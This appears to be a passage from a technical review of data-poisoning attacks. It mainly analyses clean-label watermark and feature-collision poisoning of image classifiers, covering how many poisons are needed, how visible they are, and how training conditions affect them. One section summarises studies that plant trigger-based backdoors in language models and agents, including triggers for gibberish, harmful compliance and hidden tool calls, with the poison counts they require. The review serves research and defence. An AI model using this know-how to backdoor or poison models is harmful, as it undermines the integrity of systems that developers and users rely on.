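| Warm start | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 63% |
| Warm start | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
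| Warm start | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 78% |

With frozen layers, clean data dilute the poisons. The same 250 poisons succeeded in 93% of trials among 2,500 pictures and in 14% among 25,000. When poisons made up 1% of the pictures, the success rate showed no steady trend as their number grew, and it stayed between 10% and 23% with 10 or more poisons. For this attack in this setting, the share of poisons predicts success better than their number. This makes sense because the last layer has a fixed number of weights, so each clean picture it must fit leaves it less freedom to fit the poisons.

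The 93% result also requires an unrealistic attacker. The benchmark's training set has 250 pictures per class and all the poisons come from one class, so with 250 poisons every training picture of that class would be a poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 out of 250 a large budget. These poisons also could not include a 30% overlay, since no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, so the frozen-layer rows show how the number of poisons affects feature collision without a watermark.

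The warm-start rows, which do involve the overlay, fit neither measure. Fifty poisons did better among 50,000 pictures than among 5,000, although their share was ten times smaller. The larger set gives the network ten times as many weight updates over the same number of epochs, which may have helped the attack. But that doesn't explain why 500 poisons did worse than 50 in a set of the same size. That 14-point difference is only about two standard errors, so it may be partly chance.

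### A near-constant number in language models

The best evidence on how many poisons are needed comes from text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is an October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models trained on proportionally more clean text.

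The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To separate the effects of model size and data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in all.

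The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed on every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded on all of them with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The smallest model began producing gibberish after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whether the researchers had halved or doubled the clean text.

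The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisons needed hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

However, the number of poisons needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed of the training run. The number of poisons again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed three or four times as many as the gibberish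 attack. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more complex behaviour.

These experiments are only partly comparable to the watermarked-image attack, mainly because they use a trigger. The trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so extra clean documents contain nothing that counteracts the poisons. But in the image attack, the clean airplanes help keep the target classified as an airplane. Clean data should therefore dilute a triggerless attack more than a backdoor attack, though the warm-start results above don't show this.

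The text attacker also writes both the trigger and the gibberish that follows it, which is closer to setting a false label than to altering a correctly labelled frog image. The poison counts aren't directly comparable either, because the pretraining runs train a model on each poisoned document about once, whereas the 2018 network was trained on each of its 50 poisons in all ten epochs, for 500 exposures in total. The number of exposures may matter more than the number of separate poisons. In a test on an existing model, the attack needed more poisons when the researchers packed many of them into each batch, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

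The best measure also depends on what the attacker wants. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies corruption that has no trigger and makes a language model worse in general. The increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power of the poisoned share, so the share is the natural quantity to report for this kind of damage.

### Trading number against strength

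An attacker can also use fewer poisons and make each one stronger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) work out this tradeoff for a backdoor in a single artificial neuron, asking how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate when poisons make up a share π of the data.

If the features are frozen, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to 1/√π, where π is the poison share, so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature, the required strength grows only with the fourth root of 1/π, and the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. In experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and other image collections, networks that learn features also needed a weaker trigger at every poison share.

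This may help explain why the required number of poisons can look constant even if their share of the training set matters. If the training set grows 20-fold while the number of poisons stays the same, their share falls to a twentieth of what it was. The frozen model would then need a trigger about 4.5 times as strong, and the feature-learning model one only about 2.1 times as strong. A trigger that was already much stronger than necessary could still work without more poisons.

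The watermark's nearest equivalent of trigger strength is its opacity. Lowering it from 30% to 20% weakens the overlay by a factor of 1.5. If the same laws applied, an attacker who needed 50 poisons at 30% would need about 110 under the frozen-feature law (2.3 times as many) and about 250 under the feature-learning law (five times as many). The laws describe attacks with mislabelled poisons and a trigger that is also present at test time, so these numbers are only a guess. The 2018 experiments confirm only that the fainter overlay succeeded less often at the same number of poisons.

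## How visible the watermark is

A stronger overlay makes the attack more likely to work, so the attacker wants the highest opacity that nobody will notice. Whether people notice the overlay depends on what they can compare the poison with. A labeller who sees one picture at a time can compare it only with a general idea of what, for example, a frog looks like. An auditor who sees many pictures side by side may spot that some of them share a faint shape. A numerical bound applies to the pixel-by-pixel difference between a poison and its unaltered base image, which neither the labeller nor the auditor ever sees.

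The three comparisons can give different results. A 30% overlay can be hard to see in one picture, easy to see in a group of fifty and far outside the usual bound.

### One picture at a time

Shafahi and colleagues write that for some targets the overlay is not noticeable even at 30% opacity. In the caption to some example poisons, they add that a 30% overlay on a CIFAR-10 picture is often hard to recognise, and that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still label the picture "frog". They say the overlay is noticeable at 50%.

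A clean-label attack can succeed even if the labeller notices the watermark, because the labeller only has to pick the right class. Someone who sees a faint airplane over a frog may still label the image "frog". A reviewer who can discard odd-looking images is a bigger obstacle to the attack.

These claims rest on pictures in the paper, which include all 60 poisons from a successful attack on one bird. Shafahi and colleagues did not test how many labellers would notice something in the poisons. A labeller might notice less than they did, because they knew which shape to look for.

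They also report that dog pictures with a bird blended in look less disturbed than frog pictures with an airplane blended in, and that the attack on birds succeeded more often. They don't explain the difference in appearance, but one likely reason is that the overlay changes each pixel in proportion to the difference between the two pictures. A bright sky over a dark frog would change many pixels a lot, while a bird and a dog photographed against similar backgrounds would differ less. If so, an attacker who can choose the pair does not always have to make the watermark more visible to succeed more often.

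The collision step visibly alters the picture, as the overlay does. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a 30% overlay and are much less impressed by how the poisons look. They complain that several attacks described as "clean-label" often leave obvious distortions, and they print a feature-collision poison made from a picture of a cat that is no longer recognisable. A labeller could not reliably label that picture "cat", so it fails the basic requirement of a clean-label attack.

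They trace the problem to the attack's penalty on pixel changes, which discourages large changes but does not forbid them. With a watermark, the penalty also counts only changes from the blended image, so the overlay adds nothing to it. A poison can therefore have a small penalty and still differ greatly from the original cat.

The unrecognisable cat is also only a displayed example, so it shows that the attack can produce bad poisons but not how often it does. A poison's appearance depends on the class pair, the weight β and the number of optimisation steps, and neither paper reports what share of its poisons people could recognise.

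Shafahi and colleagues also suggest avoiding suspicion by making the target visible but unremarkable. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label. An attacker could put the airplane at a higher opacity in the sky behind a frog, or add Bob to group photos of Alice to get Bob classified as Alice. Shafahi and colleagues did not test this idea.

### What human inspectors catch

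Many defences need a small set of pictures that the defender knows to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed people poisoned pictures to find out whether human inspection could supply such a set.

Researchers in one study prepared 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a different attack for each version to poison 10% of its pictures. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three annotators inspected each version, and nobody inspected more than one. A web page showed each picture with its label and asked whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

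The annotators caught about 92% of the poisons when the attack changed only the labels, and about 89% in the ten attacks that also added a trigger to the picture. The triggers don't seem to have made the poisons easier to spot, even though some were clearly visible patches.

Five attacks altered the pictures but left the labels correct. The annotators missed over 86% of these poisons, close to the 90% they would have missed by flagging one picture in ten at random. They also flagged about 9% of the clean pictures. If that rate held for the clean-label sets, an annotator would have flagged about 14 of the 100 poisons and 82 of the 900 clean pictures, so only about one flag in seven would have been correct. At the same rates, an annotator checking 5,000 clean frogs and 50 poisons would flag 7 poisons and more than 450 clean pictures.

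The study did not include watermarked poisons, so this result may not apply to them. All five clean-label attacks were backdoors, namely the Label-Consistent attack, the Hidden Trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus. Zeng and colleagues tested automated methods on the poisons of Shafahi and colleagues, but they did not show those poisons to the annotators. One of the other attacks blended random noise into whole pictures, but its labels were wrong, so we can't infer from a high detection rate whether people can see a blended pattern.

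The standard version of Narcissus changes no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. A 30% overlay exceeds that limit wherever the target and the base differ by more than 53 levels. It also adds a recognisable shape instead of a computed pattern, so people may find it easier to see than Narcissus's changes. Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and they leave the effect of image resolution to future work. A faint wing that goes unnoticed at that size might be obvious in a large photograph.

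Later researchers have applied the result more widely than the study supports. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cleaning training data that starts from a few expert-checked examples. It cites the 86% figure to argue that quick visual screening cannot verify clean-label data and that each example needs careful scrutiny. It adds that inspection is unreliable for precisely the attacks it studies, which include feature collision. Of those attacks, the annotators saw only Narcissus. The advice is still sensible, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, but none of these studies measured how well people spot a 30% overlay.

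### A limit on pixel change

Researchers often set a perturbation bound, ε, on the change to any pixel value instead of asking what people can see. Schwarzschild and colleagues took their bound of 8 out of 255 from research on evasion attacks.

An overlay changes a pixel value by γ·|t − b|, where γ is the opacity and t and b are the values in the target and the base. At 30% opacity the change stays within 8 only if

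0.3 × |t − b| ≤ 8, so |t − b| ≤ 26.7.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so the two pictures can differ by at most 26 levels at that point. The same calculation for other opacities gives:

| Opacity | Largest possible change | Largest difference that stays within 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | any |
| 5% | 13 | 160 |
| 10% | 26 | 80 |
| 20% | 51 | 40 |
| 30% | 77 | 26 |
| 50% | 128 | 16 |

The highest opacity that fits for every possible pair of pictures is 8/255, or about 3%.

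The bound applies to every pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A full 30% overlay fits only if the two pictures are within 26 levels of each other at every value, which would hardly ever happen with two ordinary photographs of different things. For example, if the values in both pictures varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 85, and only about a quarter of the values would be within 26 levels of each other.

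An attacker can make the overlay fit by capping every change at 8 levels, but this removes most of the pattern. In the earlier example, on an even patch of frog, the overlay turned two neighbouring values of 200 into 164 and 194, leaving a step of 30 where the airplane had an edge. With the changes capped at 8 levels, the values become 192 and 194, which reduces the step to 2.

The attack's success rate fell sharply when Schwarzschild and colleagues imposed the bound. Shafahi and colleagues achieved full success under a tighter bound, but with frozen layers, where the attack needs no overlay.

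The measured perturbation size also depends on the reference image. Schwarzschild and colleagues measure from the clean base image. Measuring from the blended image could give a tiny perturbation at any opacity, because the reference would already include the overlay.

Even when measured properly, the bound is only a rough guide to what people see. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels exceeds it, yet a viewer who hasn't seen the original would probably notice nothing odd. A pattern within the bound can still be visible, especially on a smooth background. Schwarzschild and colleagues remark that avoiding automated detection may often matter more than looking like the original. The main advantage of a bound is that it holds every attack to the same limit, which printed examples cannot do.

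### Side by side

Shafahi and colleagues claim that an auditor would probably not flag the poisons if the auditor did not know the target and did not see all the poisons together.

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows why the second condition matters. Suppose an attacker blends an airplane into 50 frog pictures at 30% opacity. At one pixel, the values in frog pictures have a standard deviation of 60 levels, and the airplane's value is 50 levels from the frogs' average.

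In every poison, the overlay shifts the expected value of this pixel by 0.3 × 50 = 15 levels. The frog image contributes the other 70% of the value, so the variation between frogs shrinks to 0.7 × 60 = 42 levels. In a single poison, the shift of 15 is easy to mistake for this variation.

Now suppose the auditor averages all 50 poisons. The shift is the same in each, so it stays at 15. The variation between frogs partly cancels, and the average varies by only 42/√50, or about 6 levels. The shift is two and a half times as large as that variation at this pixel, and similar shifts at other pixels form the shape of the airplane. A person who looks at the poisons on one page does something similar by eye, because the frogs differ and the airplane is in the same place every time.

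If the auditor instead averages the whole class of 5,000 frog pictures, of which 50 are poisons, the shift shrinks a hundredfold to 0.15 levels. The noise is 60/√5,000, or about 0.85 levels, which is larger than the shift, so the airplane is not visible in the average.

| Pictures averaged | Poisons among them | Shift | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| 500 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
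| 5,000 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The pattern would not be visible at this pixel even in a page of 500 pictures that included every poison. The calculation leaves out the changes from the collision step, which differ from poison to poison and should partly cancel when averaged.

Using more poisons and more varied base images helps the attack, but it also makes the poisons easier for an auditor to recognise as a group. With only 10 poisons, the noise in their average would be about 13 levels, nearly as large as the shift. Averaging more poisons reduces this noise and shows the target more clearly. Averaging 50 poisons made from 50 different frogs blurs the frogs and leaves the airplane, whereas 50 poisons made from one frog would average to a sharp frog with a faint airplane over it.

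The auditor would have difficulty bringing the poisons together, because a random sample of 50 pictures from this class would contain only 0.5 poisons on average. Sorting pictures by source could help if the attacker had supplied all the poisons from one website or account, and an automated detector could produce a shortlist for a person to look at. Without such help, the auditor sees each poison among ordinary frogs and is in much the same position as the labeller.

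### Fainter patterns and more poisons

If a faint overlay is safer, an attacker might lower the opacity and add more poisons to compensate. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured this tradeoff for a backdoor.

An earlier attack blended a trigger into face photographs with the same formula that later produced the watermark. Unlike in the watermark attack, the attacker chooses the labels and must also blend the pattern into a face at test time. Each poison is a stranger's face with a faint pattern over it, labelled with the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The pattern can be faint in the training data, where someone may inspect it, and stronger at test time.

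Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, from scratch using about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their two triggers were a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a pattern of random pixels. To measure success, they blended the trigger into every face in the clean dataset and counted only the cases where the network gave the attacker's label with a probability above 85%.

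| Trigger and opacity in training | Opacity at test | 115 poisons | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 2% | 10% | 37% | 48% | 93% | 94% |
| Hello Kitty, 5% | 10% | 24% | 59% | 84% | 94% |
| Hello Kitty, 2% | 20% | 83% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Hello Kitty, 5% | 20% | 75% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Random pattern, 10% | 10% | 3% | 9% | 28% | 45% |
| Random pattern, 20% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
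| Random pattern, 10% | 20% | 38% | 54% | 86% | 96% |
| Random pattern, 20% | 20% | 54% | 75% | 75% | 93% |
| Random pattern, 10% | 50% | 69% | 97% | over 99% | 100% |
| Random pattern, 20% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |

Adding more poisons raised the success rate in every row and could make up for a very faint pattern. At 2% opacity, the Hello Kitty pattern changes no pixel by more than 5 levels. At a test opacity of 10%, the attack succeeded on 37% of faces with 115 of these faint poisons and on 93% with 577. Those 577 pictures are about 0.1% of the training data.

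With the random pattern, doubling the number of poisons made up for halving their opacity in some tests. At a test opacity of 50%, 115 poisons at 20% did about as well as 230 at 10%, and at a test opacity of 20% the same two settings tied at 54%. In Seddik and Seddik's model, an attacker with a trigger half as strong needs at least four times as many poisons. One reason for the difference may be that Chen and colleagues kept the test opacity fixed and weakened only the training pattern. The two settings did not always match, however, since 1,154 poisons at 10% clearly beat 577 at 20% when the test opacity was 20%.

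A stronger pattern in training did not always help. When the random pattern had an opacity of 10% at test time, training at 10% beat training at 20% for every number of poisons. With 577 poisons, the results were 28% and 7%. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on a strong pattern can learn to ignore weaker ones, while a network trained on a faint pattern has to become sensitive to it. The Hello Kitty results are harder to explain. At both test opacities, training at 2% did better than training at 5% with 115 poisons but worse with 230. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each setting and don't report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may account for some of these reversals.

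Making the pattern fainter also reduced accuracy on clean faces. With 1,154 poisons, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.6% at 2% opacity, compared with 97.2% at 5%. The test set had ten pictures of each person, so the drop at 2% amounts to nearly 290 pictures, far more than the ten of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Perhaps the network could no longer distinguish a 2% pattern from no pattern, and became less sure of ordinary faces. A fainter pattern is harder to see in the pictures, but the lower accuracy may reveal the attack.

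Visibility depends on the watermark's pattern as well as its opacity. Chen and colleagues show two faces, each with a 20% overlay. Hello Kitty is clearly visible in one, while the random pattern in the other is hard to notice. This is again a judgement from displayed examples, but it is plausible because people recognise a cartoon cat more readily than random dots.

How much of the face the trigger covers also matters. In another version of the attack, the trigger was a pair of glasses, blended into the training faces at 20% strength and added at full strength at test time. Medium-sized purple sunglasses needed 57 poisons for a success rate above 90%. With the same number of poisons, large black-framed reading glasses succeeded only about 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair of glasses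 they tried succeeded over 90% of the time.

A repeat of the blended attack used VGG-Face, a larger network, with every layer frozen except the last. The Hello Kitty pattern at 5% opacity needed 1,154 poisons to reach 93% success, whereas 230 had reached 96% on DeepID trained from scratch. The random pattern at 20% opacity became much easier to plant, and 11 poisons gave almost complete success. The opacity an attacker can use therefore depends on the network as well as on the viewer.

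These results do not show that Shafahi and colleagues could have used a 2% watermark, because much of the 2017 attack's effect comes from wrong labels. Human inspectors are best at catching wrong labels, although a wrong name on a stranger's face is probably harder to spot than a frog labelled "airplane". The watermark attacker keeps the labels correct and so has to rely on the picture. The overlay also has to be the target, so the attacker cannot replace it with an inconspicuous random pattern.

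In one of their 2017 tests, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned networks the trigger image, Hello Kitty, with no face behind it, and the networks always returned the attacker's label. This resembles the watermark attack, in which the target bird appears faintly in the training data and at full strength at test time. Unlike the target bird, however, Hello Kitty had no clean pictures of its own class in the training data to counteract the poisons.

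## Whether the attack works under ordinary training conditions

With 50 poisons, the attack has success rates of up to 60%, so it is "reliable", as Shafahi and colleagues call it, only in the sense that it can work more often than not. A developer would also want to know whether the same poisons still work when someone repeats the training, uses a different network or changes the training routine.

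Geiping and colleagues list several sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the changes that many routines make to each picture. They note that a fixed poisoned dataset might therefore work only some of the time, so they train eight new networks on each one. In the 2018 trials, the targets changed but training always began from the same trained network.

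### The 2018 training routine

Shafahi and colleagues retrained their small AlexNet on the poisoned data for 10 epochs, in batches of 128 images. They used Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0000185, the same as at the end of clean training. The attacker knew the network's weights at the start of retraining and had the exact target image.

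Ten epochs amount to about 3,900 steps. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a weight could drift by roughly 0.07 at most over the whole run. At a rate of 0.001, the starting rate Schwarzschild and colleagues used for clean training of the same small network, a weight could move that far in about 70 steps, less than a fifth of an epoch. The finished network therefore stayed fairly close to the one the attacker had studied.

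The experiment by Shafahi and colleagues can be read as a model of a developer who updates a finished classifier by training it gently on the old data and a few new pictures. The base images came from the test set, so the poisons were 50 pictures new to the network, added to the 50,000 it had already been trained on. On this reading, an attacker who can tamper with only the last few epochs is less contrived than it may seem. The experiment is a poor model of a developer who trains a new network or adapts an existing one to a new task.

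### Why the rebuilt attack did better

The rebuilt attack, also with 50 poisons and a 30% overlay, succeeded in 92 of 100 trials (95% confidence interval roughly 87% to 97%). By this measure, Shafahi and colleagues were right to call the attack "reliable" in the setting they described, and their own figures understate its success rate.

In 2018 the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes when the bases were frogs. The rebuilt attack succeeded in 80% of trials with the same two classes, so the choice of classes doesn't explain the improvement. It did even better on random pairs of classes, so airplanes and frogs seem to be a fairly hard combination.

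Longer retraining may explain part of it. If Schwarzschild and colleagues used the learning rate their formula gives, the 20 epochs allowed the weights to move about 1.7 times as far as in 2018. The formula is 0.001 × 0.5⁶, which is 0.0000156, but they print the result as 0.00015625, ten times as much. The smaller number is probably right, since they describe the rate as the lowest in their clean training, which halves a rate of 0.001 six times. If they used the larger one, each step was about eight times as large as in 2018.

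Schwarzschild and colleagues may also have used stronger poisons. They give the step size and the number of rounds but not β, the weight that limits how far a poison can depart from the blended image. Their unrecognisable cat suggests that at least some poisons departed a long way. Part of the rise from 60% to 92% may therefore have come from stronger poisons that were also easier to see, though this is a guess. The single network of 2018 may also have been unusually hard to poison.

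### Augmentation

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one part of the rebuilt experiment at a time, running 100 trials of each version. They first tested normalisation and augmentation, which most developers use to prepare their pictures. Normalisation rescales the pixel values so that each colour has a similar average and spread. Augmentation crops each picture at random and sometimes mirrors it, so the network rarely trains on the same pixels twice.

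With both in place, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 42%. It was 51% when they also replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method that applies one learning rate to all weights and that most developers of image classifiers preferred at the time. The difference of 9 points has a standard error of about 7, so the choice of method may not affect feature collision at all. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, which fits their results for the attack of Zhu and colleagues, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12%, but not those for feature collision.

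Normalisation alone hardly changed the small network, whose test accuracy went from 74.0% to 74.5%. Augmentation raised it to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD, so augmentation is the likelier cause of the attack's decline. There are two plausible ways in which it could work:

- A network that has learned more from the other airplanes may hold the target in its class more firmly.
- Crops and flips during retraining would disturb the poisons themselves. A crop shifts the finely tuned pixel changes of the collision step, and a flip turns the overlay into a mirror image of the target.

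The experiment can't separate these explanations. Schwarzschild and colleagues say they added augmentation to the clean training, but not whether they kept it when they retrained on the poisons.

An attacker can also prepare for augmentation. Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation cut the success rate of their gradient method from 100% to about 33%, but randomly cropping and flipping the poisons while optimising them raised it back to about 91%. If the same precaution helps watermarked poisons, 42% and 51% are low estimates of what a careful attacker could achieve.

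### A different network

Changing the network to ResNet-18 lowered the attack's success rate far more, to 4%. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and shortcuts that carry information past some of them, which makes deep networks easier to train. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose it because developers are unlikely to use a cut-down AlexNet.

The poisons may not have caused all of those successes. Without augmentation, clean ResNet-18 networks misclassified about 13% of the test pictures. Spread over nine wrong classes, that averages about 1.4% for any particular wrong class. Unless Schwarzschild and colleagues excluded targets that the clean network got wrong, one or two successes in 100 attacks would be ordinary mistakes. For the small network, with its 26% error rate, the same calculation gives about 3%.

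The collapse on ResNet-18 fits the idea that a more capable network can separate the target from 50 varied poisons. But the attack may also have failed before retraining began. The rebuilt attack limited the collision step to 1,200 rounds with a fixed step size, and those settings suited the small network. On ResNet-18 they may have left the poisons far from the target in feature space. Measuring that distance would settle the question, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report it. Clean-label poisoning can work on ResNets, since MetaPoison succeeds on ResNet20 without any overlay.

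Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not know the victim's design. They made the poisons on the small network and then trained a ResNet-18 on them. Success was again 4%. This result can't show that the attack depends on knowing the network, because the attack had already failed on ResNet-18 in the earlier test. They don't state that the attacker knew the network in that test, but this was probably the difference, since a backdoor attack scored 18% there and 2% here. Measuring the value of the attacker's knowledge would require two different networks, each of which the attack can defeat when aimed at it.

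### Limits on the poison and changes to the target

Schwarzschild and colleagues also limited every pixel change to 8 out of 255, and success fell to 7%. A drop was expected, because the limit removes most of the overlay and leaves the collision step less room to change the image. The result is evidence that the attack needs large changes to its base images. It has no bearing on whether ordinary training defeats poisons with such changes, because the limit restricts the attacker and leaves the victim's training unchanged.

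For the last variation, they left the poisons and the training unchanged but mirrored the target image before the trained network classified it. They wanted to test the attack on a new photograph of the same object, and used mirroring as a substitute because they could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again. The success rate again fell to 7%.

The drop makes sense for a network trained without flips, because the airplane in the overlay faces one way and nothing in the training encourages the network to treat its mirror image the same way. A network trained with flips might respond to both versions, so the drop could be smaller. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard 7% as an upper bound for heavily changed pictures, but a second photograph from almost the same angle might resemble the original more closely than a mirror image does.

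How much this matters depends on the use. A retailer who wants a filter to block a competitor's standard email may know its exact contents in advance. But a camera at a staffed security desk takes a new picture of each face, so an attacker there needs poisons that work across different photographs of the same person.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

In a more common kind of warm start, developers take a network trained for one task and train all its layers on another. Schwarzschild and colleagues included this case in their benchmark. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and trained every layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. They trained for 40 epochs with augmentation and an initial learning rate of 0.01. Even allowing for the change from Adam to SGD, this is much more vigorous than the 2018 retraining.

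Feature collision succeeded in 4% of trials when the attacker knew the starting weights. The rate was 3% against another ResNet-18 with different weights, and 3.5% on average against two other designs. Networks trained on this little data misclassify about a fifth of CIFAR-10's test pictures, so ordinary mistakes would put about 2% of targets in the attacker's class. But the poisons' pixel values could differ from those of their base images by at most 8 out of 255, so they could not contain an intact 30% overlay.

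One variation of the rebuilt attack comes closer to testing the watermark on a new task. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the small network with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, feature collision succeeded 16% of the time. That is far below the baseline of 92%, but above the 4% for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers cite such results as a sign that attacks designed for transfer learning can do better when the old and new data differ. They don't specify whether the lower layers could change in this variation, so the result may apply to frozen networks rather than end-to-end training.

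### Training from scratch

In the benchmark's hardest test, networks are trained from random weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues put 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and trained for 200 epochs with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. They tested 100 sets of poisons on each of three network architectures. Feature collision never succeeded against ResNet-18, but it succeeded once against MobileNetV2 and three times against VGG11, a success rate of 1.33% over 300 training runs. Clean ResNet-18 networks trained this way misclassify about 5% of test pictures, which would place about 0.6% of targets in the attacker's class by accident, so the poisons may have had no effect.

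The matching figure for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs drawn from ImageNet, is higher, at 4%, but it comes from one success in 25 trials, with 250 poisons in each. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%. In June 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain, listed the same two figures and had no separate entry for watermarked poisons.

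Neither figure measures how well the watermark works. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the overlay only when they describe the rebuilt attack, and the benchmark limited changes to every poison to 8 out of 255. They may have blended in the target first and then reduced any changes that exceeded the limit, but little of the overlay would have remained.

Geiping and colleagues showed that feature collision can work against networks trained from random starting weights. They used the feature-collision objective of Shafahi and colleagues in their own procedure, which applies random crops and flips while making the poisons, and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. They do not mention a watermark overlay. For each of ten combinations of target and poison class, they trained eight new networks. The attack succeeded in 52.5% of runs against a small six-layer network, with pixel changes of up to 32 out of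 255. Against ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16, it succeeded in one of 80 runs (1.25%).

The network is the more likely cause of that gap, because gradient matching, tested in the same two settings, did about equally well in both. The stricter limit could still account for some of it. Geiping and colleagues also attribute the difference to the network, noting that collisions worked only in the shallower network.

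The same pattern appears with a warm start, where the rebuilt attack succeeded in 92% of trials on the small network and 4% on ResNet-18. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, since the warm-start attack used only 50 poisons and they had an overlay. Still, the choice of network seems to have mattered more than whether training began from random weights. This weakens the usual explanation that feature collision fails from scratch because the features are still forming, since the attack should then fail on the small network too.

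### What an intact watermark might do from scratch

None of these experiments involved training a network from random weights on pictures with an intact 30% overlay. There are two reasons to expect the attack to have some effect in that setting. A network trained from scratch would be trained on the airplane's pattern from the first epoch. Geiping and colleagues also observe that a poison identical to the target would push the weights in the attacker's direction at every stage of training, and a 30% overlay makes a poison more like the target.

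The collision step is the weaker half of the attack in this setting, because the attacker has to compute it on a stand-in network. The 2018 ablation on one airplane suggests that the overlay is not enough without it. Augmentation would also mirror the overlay about half the time. The network would learn from thousands of clean airplanes alongside the poisons, at learning rates high enough to rebuild its features completely.

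The missing experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could train ResNet-18 from scratch with ordinary augmentation on 50, and then 500, watermarked frogs, and repeat this for many targets with and without the collision step. Benchmarks probably leave this experiment out partly because researchers came to treat a small limit on pixel changes as part of what "clean-label" means. Geiping and colleagues, for instance, classify attacks that superimpose the target separately from clean-label attacks, even though the frogs keep their correct labels.

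The results for feature collision, with and without the overlay, support different conclusions in different settings:

| Setting | Overlay | Success rate | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start on the same data, small network | 30% | 53–60% in 2018, 92% in 2021 | Works on most targets |
| The same, with normalisation and augmentation | 30% | 42–51% | Works about half the time |
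| The same as the first row, with ResNet-18 | 30% | 4% | Rarely works, for reasons that remain unclear |
| The same as the first row, with the target mirrored | 30% | 7% | Depends heavily on the exact image |
| Fine-tuning every layer of ResNet-18 on a new task | A remnant at most | 4% | Bounded collisions rarely work; the watermark is untested |
| From scratch, six-layer network | None described | 52.5% | Collisions can work without a warm start |
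| From scratch, standard networks, CIFAR-10 | A remnant at most | About 1% | Bounded collisions fail; the watermark is untested |

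## Attacks that spread the signal without an overlay

A watermark links every poison to the target by copying some of the target's pixels into it. Four attacks published in 2019 and 2020 instead set a condition on the poisons as a group, without copying pixels, so a single poison may have little in common with the target. Convex polytope and bullseye polytope arrange the poisons in feature space, while MetaPoison and gradient matching work with the changes that training makes to the network's weights.

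### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues thought the watermark achieved little given how much of the target it added to the poisons. By their count, mixing up to 30% of the target into about 40 poisons still succeeded only about 60% of the time. They also objected to feature collision, because making every poison match the target's features tends to make traces of the target visible in the poison images.

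Their convex polytope attack relaxes this requirement. The poisons' features can differ from the target's as long as some weighted average of them matches it. For k poisons x₁ to xₖ, the attacker minimises

‖f(t) − (c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

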